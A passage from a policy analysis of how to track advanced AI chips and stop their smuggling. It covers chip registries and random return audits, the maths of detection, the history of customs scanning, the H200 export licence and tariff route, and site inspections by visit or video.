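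A registry that began with next month's production would first need to give each chip an identity that is hard to remove or copy. Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a physical identifier during manufacture, and mention the physically unclonable function, which uses each chip's random irregularities as a fingerprint. They say it is an open question how to do this cheaply without harming the chip. Printed serial numbers are a weak substitute, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly stuck manufacturer's labels and serial numbers onto dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a quick check and confirming with attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

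The maker then records the chip under its first owner's name. The small number of firms helps most at this step, though it doesn't guarantee that the named owner is the real one. A registry would have listed the 2 million chips that TSMC allegedly made for Huawei's front companies with the correct numbers, but under the front companies' names.

Every later sale or move between sites needs a report. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose building this into export licensing. A seller's licence would identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, and firms with good records could earn an exemption if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. The buyer should also confirm each report, because otherwise a dishonest seller could clear its own entry by naming a customer who never received anything. Matching reports still prove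 little if both parties are lying. Forged records like those alleged in the Super Micro case would have kept a registry entry looking accurate.

A BIS officer or an accredited private auditor therefore has to compare the entries with the chips. Belfield would send auditors to suppliers at every stage from the factory to the data centre, but he thinks they need not examine every chip or every seller. Training a leading model takes many chips, so a random sample would probably include some of the missing ones. Sampling works less well against a buyer who buys a few hundred at a time from each of several dealers.

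Belfield assigns responsibility for a missing chip to the last holder in the chain of custody, which is stricter than the knowledge standard in current US law. The last holder can't plead ignorance, because the record shows that it never passed the chip on. An honest dealer therefore has a strong reason to get each buyer's confirmation and check carefully who the buyer is. The penalties that Hendrycks and colleagues list are fines, criminal charges and a ban on future shipments, which work on companies that intend to stay in business. If the last holder is a shell company that closed last month, there is nobody to punish. A refundable deposit would at least take the money in advance, and the registry would return it only to an owner who could still show the chip.

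The last entry is retirement. Hendrycks and colleagues want officials to verify the disposal of any chip that its owner declares broken or obsolete, much as inspectors do with chemical weapons, so that "dead" chips don't reappear for sale. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. If that rate held for the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, technicians would replace about 91,000 a year, compared with the median CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. One fleet is weak evidence for a world figure, and many of the replaced chips presumably go back to the manufacturer for repair. Still, if retirements were recorded carelessly, the registry would accumulate errors on roughly the scale of the smuggling it was meant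 to reveal.

### Asking owners to send chips back

Avellar and Grunewald's most original suggestion is to have owners send chips to inspectors, rather than have inspectors visit. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from its registry and give each owner a short deadline, for example 24 to 48 hours, to send the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. Staff there would check the chip against the records, and BIS would return it. A chip that arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived would trigger an investigation.

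The deadline matters because a chip can easily arrive in time from within the country but may not from abroad. Avellar and Grunewald add that owners could be required to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to post the chip from somewhere else. They rate the method's effectiveness as high, the same as for in-person visits.

I would be a little less generous than that if the smuggler stays in touch with the buyer.

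The carrier's record shows where the parcel was shipped from, but not where the chip was the day before. Southern China is a few hours' flight from Singapore, so a smuggler with a cooperative customer could fly the chip back and ship it from Singapore by FedEx. For each request, he would have to pull the requested chip out of a working cluster and carry it through customs in both places. The expense and effort would deter many smugglers, though a large one might accept them.

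The scheme would also be demanding for embassies, which would need secure storage, standard procedures and staff who can spot a replica or a genuine chip marked with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The argument that owners would hardly notice the requests is based mainly on the 0.45% of chips that data centres already replace each year. Technicians therefore know how to do it, and BIS could lend a spare while the original was away. This is convincing for a programme that requests a few hundred chips worldwide, but weaker for one that tests each owner separately. A data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so 50 requests would more than double the work and 300 would add nearly seven times the usual amount. The study covers two older chip generations, and removing a chip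 from a newer, more tightly integrated machine may take longer.

### How many requests are enough

If a share *p* of an owner's registered chips is missing, a single random request lands on a chip that is still there with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* requests all land on chips that are there is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one missing chip is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

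| Share of chips missing | 50 requests | 300 requests | 3,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection requires about 3/*p* requests. This number doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so when *p* is 1%, 300 requests work as well for a million chips as for 20,000.

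The Megaspeed case shows how effective this could be when a large share of chips is suspected missing. If the 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for among its reported 136,000 were really gone, ten random requests would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If they were still in their boxes, Megaspeed could have mailed back any that were requested without switching off a server. Investigators would have learned more from either result than from the long argument over the boxes.

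The formula assumes that requests are truly random, so that an owner can't guess which chips to keep at hand, and that every registered chip is equally likely to be drawn. It treats the draws as independent, which is accurate when the sample is a small part of the stock and slightly understates the odds of detection when it isn't. It also assumes that a missing chip always fails the test. If smugglers flew back or faked half of the missing chips requested, 300 requests would detect a 1% loss 78% of the time instead of 95%. The formula covers only chips in the registry, because a chip that never had an entry can't be drawn.

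The assumption most likely to fail is that the records are otherwise correct. Suppose an honest owner has clerical errors in 1% of its entries, because of late reports or broken chips that nobody removed from the records. The same arithmetic then gives a 95% chance that 300 requests find at least one "missing" chip. An investigator would have to look at how many requests fail. An owner who has diverted a tenth of its chips would fail about five requests in 50, far more than clerical error would explain. An owner who has diverted 1% would be hard to distinguish from an honest one with these clerical errors.

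Sampling therefore detects bulk diversion well but small-scale diversion poorly. That is a reasonable fit for the known cases, since the two largest, Super Micro and Megaspeed, both involve alleged bulk diversion. But 300 requests spread across all owners worldwide would show only that some chips are missing somewhere, which is already known. To learn which owners are losing them, BIS has to sample each one, and 50 requests to each of 500 owners comes to 25,000 parcels.

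### Watching earlier stages of production

A registry also depends on factories reporting all of their output. Sastry and colleagues call unreported chips "ghost chips", after the homemade "ghost guns" that carry no serial number. They think a factory is unlikely to hide chips, and that advanced manufacturing is too difficult for anyone to run a secret factory anywhere near the leading edge. To check, inspectors could put measuring instruments on the production line or look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials.

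An inspector could do a similar check by comparing a packager's output with its memory deliveries. Suppose each accelerator needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a packager receives 6 million stacks and reports 980,000 accelerators, its reported output accounts for 5.88 million stacks, and the remaining 120,000 would be enough for another 20,000 chips. Some of those stacks will be defective or still in storage. To tell whether the rest went into unreported chips, the inspector would need the packager's scrap records, but chipmakers guard their failure rates closely. The check would expose a large hidden production run more reliably than a small one.

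Belfield notes that many upstream steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, whereas each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate limits on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59. BIS already makes some use of this concentration. Avellar and Grunewald mention that chip factories must send the bureau quarterly reports on certain customers that design chips. Like the November licensing rule, these reports concern who ordered the chips, and they are not a count of the chips that left the factory.

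Chipmaking machines are easier to follow than chips because they are few, enormous and hard to move. ChinaTalk's proposal notes that BIS has historically checked the location of lithography equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten would go further and presume against any transfer of such equipment outside the monitored group. They expect secret chip factories to become more practical as dangerous AI needs less computing power, although a factory would still be easier to find than the small data centres it supplied. For now, China's factories are not secret, but no foreign inspector counts the chips they make. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

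### Chips sold before the count began

If a registry started tomorrow, millions of chips would already be in use. Manufacturers could provide serial numbers and the names of first buyers for many of them, but some of those buyers may have resold their chips years ago.

Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, each government or company would first declare its chips. Inspectors would visit and count them, and cameras would then watch for chips leaving the site. After that, the registry would need to track only new production and movements. But dishonest owners who didn't declare their chips would have no entry for an auditor to check. Nuclear inspectors have had this problem. Avellar and Grunewald write that early inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, relied heavily on checking individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's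 secret weapons programme.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips could stay hidden. After they exclude chips whose owners a determined search would probably identify, about a million remain unaccounted for, which they use as a rough ceiling on the largest possible secret cluster. Few people think anyone has hidden a million chips in one place, but the public evidence doesn't rule out clusters of many thousands.

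Belfield argues that old stock is less of a worry because new generations arrive so quickly that a hoard soon falls behind, and anyone competing at the frontier has to keep buying. This applies less to everyone else. The H100 dates from 2022, and smugglers were still paying to move it in 2025. Old chips also matter more if, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, better algorithms reduce the computing power that dangerous systems need. A registry would gradually cover more of the world's computing power as new chips replaced old ones, but this could take years.

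### Who would keep the list

BIS is the obvious agency to run a registry that serves American export controls, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that it do so. They concede that covering chips resold from third countries requires help from foreign dealers and governments, which may not be available everywhere.

According to Convergence Analysis, the United States has precedents for making American companies report transfers, as it does for military goods, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. It could try to extend the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Firms that refused to report would risk losing access to American suppliers and future AI chips. The group expected substantial protests from allies. It also thought the president could order BIS to create a registry but would need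 Congress to fund it.

Congress is now closer to acting, though on something narrower. Eastland reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location checks on exported AI chips, which would provide a chip's location for a registry but not its owner.

Belfield proposes that allies share the work through a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons. Member countries would track their advanced chips and withhold large quantities from countries that didn't meet agreed standards, and an international agency like the IAEA would carry out inspections. He notes that the essential suppliers are in only five places (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), so a small group could start the agreement. Countries that buy chips would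 then join to get access to them.

He acknowledges the drawbacks. Countries that buy many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could resent a club that decides what they may have, and critics already make the same complaint about the nuclear treaty. China would probably stay out. An allied registry would therefore work for export controls but be of little use for a treaty mainly between Washington and Beijing. Koopmanschap and Barten, who analyze such treaties, don't address who would run the registry or how the two governments would check each other's enforcement.

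Separate national lists may come first. Malaysia's planned disclosure rule for GPU imports would produce one, and The Vanguard USA notes that American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries must meet reporting requirements to keep their exemption from licensing. Separate lists are better than none, but each covers only one end of an international sale. If Malaysia records a chip as leaving for Thailand and Thailand records nothing, someone has to compare the two lists to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that allies share reports of suspicious shipments. They also suggest that even China has reason to guard its own chips from terrorists, much as Russia and the United States had reason to cooperate on securing Soviet nuclear material. A Chinese registry kept for that purpose might be quite accurate, but foreigners would be unable to verify it.

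### Privacy and power

Sastry and colleagues ask whose privacy their proposed tracking would infringe and how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse the information. They say policymakers should answer these questions before creating a registry. As a partial answer, they point out that governments already record people crossing borders and that American businesses must report cash payments above $10,000.

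Limiting the registry to data-centre chips removes most of the concern about individuals. Belfield cites an estimate he made with Sastry and others that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so nobody would have to register a laptop or a games console. The exemption leaves a loophole, because some consumer graphics cards can also run AI models, but closing it would mean registering millions of ordinary people.

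The concern about power is harder to answer. Convergence Analysis says that a registry wouldn't restrict anyone by itself, so it would do little harm to innovation. But it also says that a registry would make later restrictions easier, such as limits on how much computing power an organisation may have. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a registry for that purpose. Companies that see registration as the first step towards a cap on their computing power are therefore reading the proposals correctly, whether or not a cap is a good idea.

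The list would also be worth stealing. Sastry and colleagues warn, about a related proposal for companies to report the computing power they use, that the collected reports would attract spies and that staff moving between the regulator and rival firms could take secrets with them. A complete registry of locations adds a military risk, because it would also serve as a target list. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know reliably where every advanced chip is, and in the same paper they describe a world in which rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage, or even bomb, each other's data centres. Recording the owner and country of each chip but not its address would reduce that danger, but it would slow the random audit, since the inspector would first have to ask the owner where to go.

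## Inspecting goods at the border

An accurate registry would show an officer which chips should be in Singapore, but somebody still has to compare the list with the goods. The border is a natural place to do this because goods stop there and officials have the legal power to open them. In other trades, officers have come closest to finding diverted goods at a tolerable cost when they already had a good idea which boxes to open, or when a second look could settle a suspicion in minutes. Smuggled chips usually travel with plausible papers, and without a registry, an officer who opens the box cannot quickly tell whether the chips inside are where they should be.

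### How customs chooses what to open

Customs officers open very few boxes, so most of their work is choosing which ones to open. The fullest account of American practice is *Supply Chain Security* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. The audit covers goods arriving by sea. At least 24 hours before a container is loaded at a foreign port, the shipping line must send a cargo manifest to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US customs agency. Since 2009 importers have had to supply ten more pieces of information, and the shipping line two. A computer model, the Automated Targeting System, applies weighted rules to these documents and gives each shipment a risk score.

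Officers then decide which of the high-scoring containers to examine. They can take an X-ray or gamma-ray image of a container, or open it and search. According to the Congressional Budget Office's 2016 report *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, about 12 million containers entered US ports each year, and CBP classed about 5% of those arriving by sea as high-risk and imaged them. Officers opened a container if the image showed something that looked dangerous or didn't match the manifest.

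The method depends on a sound idea of what counts as risky. GAO reported in 2013 that CBP had not regularly assessed the risks at foreign ports since 2005, though CBP has since drawn up a risk map that it can update every year. In January 2026, a GAO director described a more basic gap in testimony to Congress about scanning equipment. CBP had made it a core requirement in 2015 to inspect every "high-risk" commercial vehicle and container, but it had never clearly defined "high-risk" (Benedict 2026, *Border Security*). Its officials weren't sure what the phrase was meant to cover, so they had not reported any results.

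CBP also examines fewer containers from companies that tighten their own security under a voluntary partnership. This is a sensible way to save effort when the danger is a stranger slipping something into an honest firm's cargo, but it would work less well for chips. The largest alleged diversion ran through Super Micro, an established American manufacturer with its own compliance staff, the sort of company a trusted-trader list would probably include.

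Export controls face a further difficulty because this inspection system is aimed at imports. CBO notes that CBP does not routinely scan or image containers leaving the United States. Exporters file declarations, and officers stop and examine outgoing shipments only when something looks wrong. Smugglers usually send chips through a third country, so American officers see at most the first leg of the journey, and the papers for that leg are usually in order. Officers in countries such as Malaysia are best placed to notice the second leg, but those countries have no particular reason to spend money enforcing an American rule.

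### Scanning every container

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress worried that terrorists would ship a nuclear weapon to an American port. Estimates of the damage ranged from $58 billion to $1 trillion. In 2006 Congress ordered a trial at three foreign ports in which every container would be scanned before it sailed. It told the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, to expand the system only once the equipment had a low enough false-alarm rate and would not significantly slow trade.

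A year later Congress removed those conditions and set a deadline. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* bars any container loaded from July 2012 onwards unless it was imaged and checked for radiation at a foreign port. The earlier conditions became grounds for delay. The secretary of homeland security may postpone the deadline by two years at a time, as often as necessary, by certifying that any two of six problems exist. The problems include too many false alarms, a lack of suitable equipment, and a significant effect on trade. The law didn't settle who would scan the containers or who would pay.

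Seven ports agreed to take part, and five started scanning. GAO compared the share of US-bound containers that each port imaged.

| Port | US-bound containers, fiscal 2008 | Share imaged |
|---|---|---|
| Southampton, UK | 20,687 | 56% |
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |

Over a full year, those rates would cover about 250,000 containers, or 2.5% of the 9.8 million that the United States received in fiscal 2008. Even that figure makes the trial look better than it was, because CBP had already picked out most of the containers scanned at Hong Kong and Busan as high-risk. These two big ports offered only one terminal each, out of nine at Hong Kong and eight at Busan. Scanning was voluntary at both because drivers worried about radiation from the imaging machines.

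Some obstacles were physical. Containers that arrived at Southampton by rail had to be moved onto lorries to reach the scanner, at about $60 each, and the terminal operator stopped paying for this after six months. Containers being transferred between ships were even harder to scan, because they spent little time on the quay and no proven technology could scan them there. They made up about half of Hong Kong's US-bound containers and 87% of Singapore's. Singapore signed up but withdrew before scanning began, after it and the American government agreed that the delays would outweigh the benefits.

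Host governments also had their own work to do. British customs withdrew its staff after six months because the scanning was keeping them from jobs such as looking for drugs. Hong Kong's officials saw no gain for their own port's security. Honduras wanted to continue, and the images had helped its own officers find narcotics. For about two months, the terminal operator at one port stopped telling CBP which containers were going to the United States, and CBP couldn't compel it to share the information. A chip check in Johor or Singapore would depend on the same kind of goodwill, and it is hard to see what comparable benefit Malaysia would get from one. Tax revenue is one possibility, if smugglers also understate the value of what they import.

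The trial had cost the US government about $100 million by June 2009. CBO later estimated that equipping all 453 foreign ports that load containers for the United States would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years, or $150 to $220 per container. Continuing to image 5% of containers would cost $1.3 billion over the same period. Equipping only the 121 busiest ports would cost $12 billion to $22 billion, but other countries might then demand that the United States scan its own exports, which would roughly double the total. Imaging every container on arrival at an American port would cost $4 billion to $8 billion and catch ordinary contraband just as well, but it would be a poor defence against a bomb that could go off in the harbour.

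No secretary ever enforced the deadline. In May 2012 Janet Napolitano told Congress that going ahead would hurt trade and that many foreign ports lacked the space, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, postponed it again in 2014 and made clear that he opposed the requirement. In 2016 he issued the third postponement, until 2018, in a friendlier letter in which he promised to work towards full scanning and asked industry for ideas, The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution* reported. Congress left the mandate in the U.S. Code and in 2018 told the department to ask for proposals, at least once every five years, to improve scanning at American ports.

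A similar goal has gone badly on American soil, which weakens the objection that foreigners were to blame. In 2021 Congress required a plan to scan, by 2027, every vehicle and freight train entering the country by land. Benedict testified that CBP raised the share of commercial vehicles scanned from 16% in fiscal 2020 to 27% in fiscal 2024, and of passenger vehicles from 2% to 8%. The estimated cost of installing a lorry scanner rose from $1.3 million to $4.1 million, and CBP didn't expect to finish the planned installations until December 2029. It also lacked staff to read the images, and its plan left out some of the busiest crossings because they had no room for the machines.

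### Radiation detectors

CBP did come close to complete coverage with a simpler device, the radiation portal monitor, which is a large detector that lorries drive past on their way out of a port. By April 2009 CBP had 409 of them at American ports, and about 98% of arriving containers went past one. By 2016, according to CBO, the agency was checking every container that came in by sea or land.

But many harmless goods, including some ceramic tiles, are slightly radioactive. When a container sets off the alarm, an officer checks it with a handheld instrument that identifies the material, which GAO found took another five to ten minutes. If 1% of 12 million containers a year set off an alarm for an innocent reason, officers would have 120,000 nuisance alarms to clear. At ten minutes each, that is 20,000 hours of work, or about a dozen full-time jobs. Lorries would queue and importers would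 complain, but the labour would be cheap for a check on all 12 million containers.

A portal that could identify the material by itself would save most of that time. The government's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office tried to develop a second generation of portals, but they never worked well enough to deploy, and the programme ended in 2012, according to *Johnson latest DHS secretary to waive 100 percent cargo screening mandate*. CBP kept using its existing detectors. Senator Tom Coburn said at a Senate hearing, reported by SecurityInfoWatch, that the government had spent $2.1 billion on CBP's cargo programmes to fulfil a mandate that officials now said they would never meet.

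Nobody can judge the detectors by what they have caught, because at the time of its audit GAO knew of no case in which anyone had used a container to carry a weapon of mass destruction. A smuggler could also wrap the material in shielding, so Congress wanted an image as well as a radiation reading. The portals show that checking every shipment is affordable when the goods give off a signal and a second check can settle each alarm within minutes.

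### Why most alarms are false

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1,000,000 shipments cross a border, 100 of them are illicit, and a check catches 90% of the illicit ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 illicit shipments and 9,999 legal ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real.

If *b* is the share of shipments that are illicit, *c* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the share of honest shipments that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

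*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is very small, honest shipments make up most of the denominator, so improving *c* from 90% to 100% would hardly change the result. Reducing *f* changes it a great deal, and so does checking a group in which illicit goods are more common. The table compares the original check with a check that makes a tenth as many mistakes, and with the original check used only on the 20,000 shipments with the highest risk scores. The last case assumes that 80 of the 100 illicit shipments are among those 20,000.

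| Check | Illicit shipments caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shipments, 1% wrongly flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All shipments, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Riskiest 20,000, 1% wrongly flagged | 72 | 199 | 27% |

Risk scoring loses 18 of the 90 catches but spares officers 98% of the false alarms. That tradeoff is the argument for the way customs agencies already work, and it is why CBP's foreign partners complained that scanning everything would take officers away from the containers that deserved attention.

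The time it takes to clear each alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. If each of the 10,089 alarms took ten minutes to clear, they would occupy one officer for about a year. If each took a full working day, because someone had to phone a foreign buyer and wait for documents, they would occupy nearly 50 officers for a year.

The calculation also assumes that smugglers don't react. A terrorist or a chip dealer will learn what raises a risk score and avoid it by using an ordinary-looking company, a routine description of the goods and a route with no history of trouble. If that reduced the number of illicit shipments in the top 20,000 from 80 to 20, officers would catch 18 of the 100 illicit shipments and still have about 200 false alarms. The usual remedy is to check some of the remaining shipments at random, since smugglers can't prepare for that. But checking a random 1% of the other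 980,000 would catch less than 1% of the illicit shipments among them, because checks miss some.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Scanners and databases can obscure how much border inspection depends on customs officers. That dependence is easier to see during the Industrial Revolution, when Britain tried to keep its textile and other machinery from foreign competitors. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short essay about the historian David Jeremy's study of the attempt between 1780 and 1843, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports, where customs officers were supposed to stop it, and that insurers sold policies against the risk of discovery. Parliament and successive governments eventually gave up most of the restrictions as unenforceable.

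The price of the insurance reflects how effective insurers expected the inspections to be. An insurer who expects officers to seize one cargo in 20 has to charge a little over 5% of its value. A trade in such policies suggests that merchants and insurers both regarded seizure as an ordinary business risk, like bad weather. The insurance is better evidence of how the ban worked than any count of seizures, which would show only the smugglers' failures.

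A chip smuggler who pays the manufacturer's price and sells for *m* times as much breaks even when officers seize a share 1 − 1/*m* of his goods. In the two smuggling deals for which Epoch AI lists both prices, *m* was about 1.3 and 2.1, so the smugglers would have lost money once officers seized more than roughly a fifth of the goods in one case and half in the other. Freight, bribes and the fear of prison would lower those thresholds, but more seizures would also raise the price in China and make bigger risks worthwhile. A border check that caught one shipment in 20, the rate at which CBP images sea containers, would have left both deals profitable if seizure were the smugglers' only concern.

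British officials had little help abroad and couldn't reliably identify offenders there. One exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his own reports to a British ship so that American merchants couldn't intercept them. The rules also lagged behind the technology. As valuable knowledge moved from individual craftsmen to small specialised teams and then into machine tools, British policymakers were slow to recognise that blueprints and hardware had become more important.

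The essay concludes that the modern United States has far more capacity than Britain had then, and that foreign firms now take care to obey American rules for fear of the penalties. That is true of large firms with American customers but less true of a shell company that will close in a month, and the essay predates the largest smuggling allegations. A better reason to think that chips are easier to control is that they are harder to copy. A competent workshop could copy a spinning jenny, a simple machine for spinning several threads at once, from one smuggled example. Someone with a stolen H100 can use it, but China can't yet build the factory that would reproduce it. Stopping half the chips is therefore useful, whereas British officers had to stop almost every machine.

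### How AI chips compare

AI chips are so valuable that almost any inspection would add little to their price. The hardware that Megaspeed reportedly imported was worth about $34,000 per GPU, or $270,000 for an eight-GPU server. Scanning one server at CBO's upper figure of $220 would add less than 0.1 percent to its price, and a careful examination costing $1,000 would add less than 0.5 percent. There are also few enough servers to examine. At eight chips each, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would fill about 2.5 million servers, accumulated over several years, whereas 12 million containers enter the United States every year.

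The same value makes chips easy to move, because exporters can afford to send them by air. The shipping manifests and portal monitors built for sea containers don't apply there, and a cargo can change planes in a transit airport within hours. Grunewald's range for a single smuggled shipment goes up to ten thousand chips, which would weigh about 160 tonnes in servers and need about two large cargo planes. A smuggler can also split the load into small consignments that don't stand out.

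A detector can't pick out a chip as it can uranium. An image will show that a crate contains electronics, which the shipping papers will already list. Tariff codes don't help much either. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, the advanced chips that the United States began to tax in January 2026 fall under three codes for computers and their parts, and importers need a separate performance specification to tell which goods the tax covers. One of the codes covers computer parts in general. Finding every diverted GPU would therefore require searching a large share of the world's trade in computer equipment.

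The strongest advantage of chips over uranium or spinning machines is that they have few lawful sellers. Nvidia, AMD and a few server builders know what they made and whom they sold it to. With a registry, an officer who opened a crate could read a serial number and learn within minutes whether that chip should be in that country. Registry errors would cause false alarms, at the same rate as in the illustration above if 1% of entries were out of date, but a call to the seller would resolve many of them. The border check would then work much like the radiation portals, with a quick second check to settle each alarm. Without a registry, the officer has only the shipper's papers, and in the alleged Super Micro scheme these were forged to deceive people much better informed than a border officer.

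Officers couldn't use a registry to decide which crates to open, so they would need to look at the buyers. The scale of the known cases would help. Megaspeed reportedly imported billions of dollars' worth of hardware within three years of its founding. A rule that flagged any young company importing more than, say, $100 million of AI servers would pick out few importers, and Singapore's customs would have had the data to apply it. Being flagged wouldn't prove that a company was smuggling, and smugglers could split their orders among more companies, as the smaller ones already do. Still, the rule would be an inexpensive way to choose which importers' crates to open when the servers are re-exported.

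### The H200's route through the United States

The laboratory test that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require in January 2026 for H200s bound for China also changed the chips' route. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application gets case-by-case review only if the chips leave from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send them to China from anywhere else. Because the H200 comes from Taiwan, a seller who wants a realistic chance of a licence has to fly the chips to the United States first.

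The laboratory samples each batch and must confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the exporter claimed. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. If 1% of a batch were a more powerful model, a laboratory that tested 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of noticing. Nvidia seems unlikely to attempt this fraud, since it would be risking its whole business to sell a few better chips.

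On 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect, President Trump also imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips through the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026). The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (White House, 2026), gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public bodies and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States", as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) puts it.

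Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they later export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. Goods can also pass through a foreign trade zone, a site that US law treats as outside the customs territory for most duties, without the seller paying duty. Sellers may not be able to avoid the tariff this way, because BIS's rule requires testing in an American laboratory inside the customs territory.

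The proclamation justifies the tariff as a way to encourage American manufacturing, but taxing chips that are only passing through the country is an odd way to do that. *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (Clifford, 2026) linked the tariff to a deal between the government and Nvidia. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects its share when the chips arrive. If each of the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 had entered at a value of $20,000, the duty would have come to about $4.4 billion.

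The arrangement has merits as a monitoring scheme. The customs entry, the laboratory's certificate and the export filing would give the US government three records of each shipment, which BIS could compare with the licence. BIS would know how many H200s left for China and which company was supposed to receive them. But the rule doesn't require the laboratory to record the chips' serial numbers. Recording them while the chips were in an American building would have cost almost nothing and would have let investigators trace a chip that later turned up somewhere else.

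The check therefore covered what the chips were, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on paperwork for where they went. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, certify that the chips are not for military use, and list any remote users based in China, Russia or six other countries, or owned by companies there. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but its ability to investigate inside China is limited. Its announcement said that the testing would verify the chips' "performance and security", although under the rule the laboratory certifies only their technical capabilities and functions. BIS estimated that the change would add about 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per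 application, which is little time to document a buyer's security arrangements and list its remote users.

These arrangements have barely been tested. Two days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, Bloomberg reported a claim by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but very few are known to have reached China before Nvidia stopped shipping them, so the tariff can't have raised much money.

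## Checking where a chip is after delivery

A border officer sees a chip for a few minutes, but its owner can move it at any time in the years that follow. Someone can check its location later by visiting the data centre, inspecting it by video, or sending the chip a signal over the internet and timing the reply. These methods work fairly well on running chips whose owner cooperates, but badly on chips in boxes, which is how smugglers move them.

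### Visiting the data centre

An end-use check is a visit by export officials to confirm that goods are where the exporter declared them to be. Avellar and Grunewald describe how one should work for AI chips. Before the visit, the company hands over its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, delivery records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will escort the inspectors. The inspectors then read and photograph the serial numbers on a random sample of machines and compare them with what the company reported to BIS. Even without a good list of serial numbers, an inspector can notice that a building is too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

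The advice to check credentials comes from the Super Micro case. The indictment alleges that inspectors were shown dummy servers and that a defendant posed during the inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works, since a replica would immediately fail.

A visit also covers only the day it happens and the rooms the host opens. In November 2026 Jensen Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That statement and his later Senate testimony about Megaspeed's boxes could both be true, because Nvidia could have counted every machine in the racks and missed those still in packing.

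### Watching by video

Video lets inspectors check chips without travelling, and fixed cameras also cover the days between visits. The IAEA watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq put remote-controlled cameras on missile-engine test stands. For data centres where fixed cameras aren't practical, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an employee walk through with a camera while an auditor gives directions. The auditor could choose racks without warning or have the employee hold up a code.

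Avellar and Grunewald worry most that a company could replace the live video with a fake that AI generates as the auditor watches. Unexpected instructions make this harder, as do cameras that carry their own cryptographic certificates, cameras that film one another, and laser scanners that detect movement around the machines. However, cameras that meet the IAEA's standard are not on general sale, and Avellar and Grunewald couldn't confirm that the most suitable commercial model stamps its pictures with a location.

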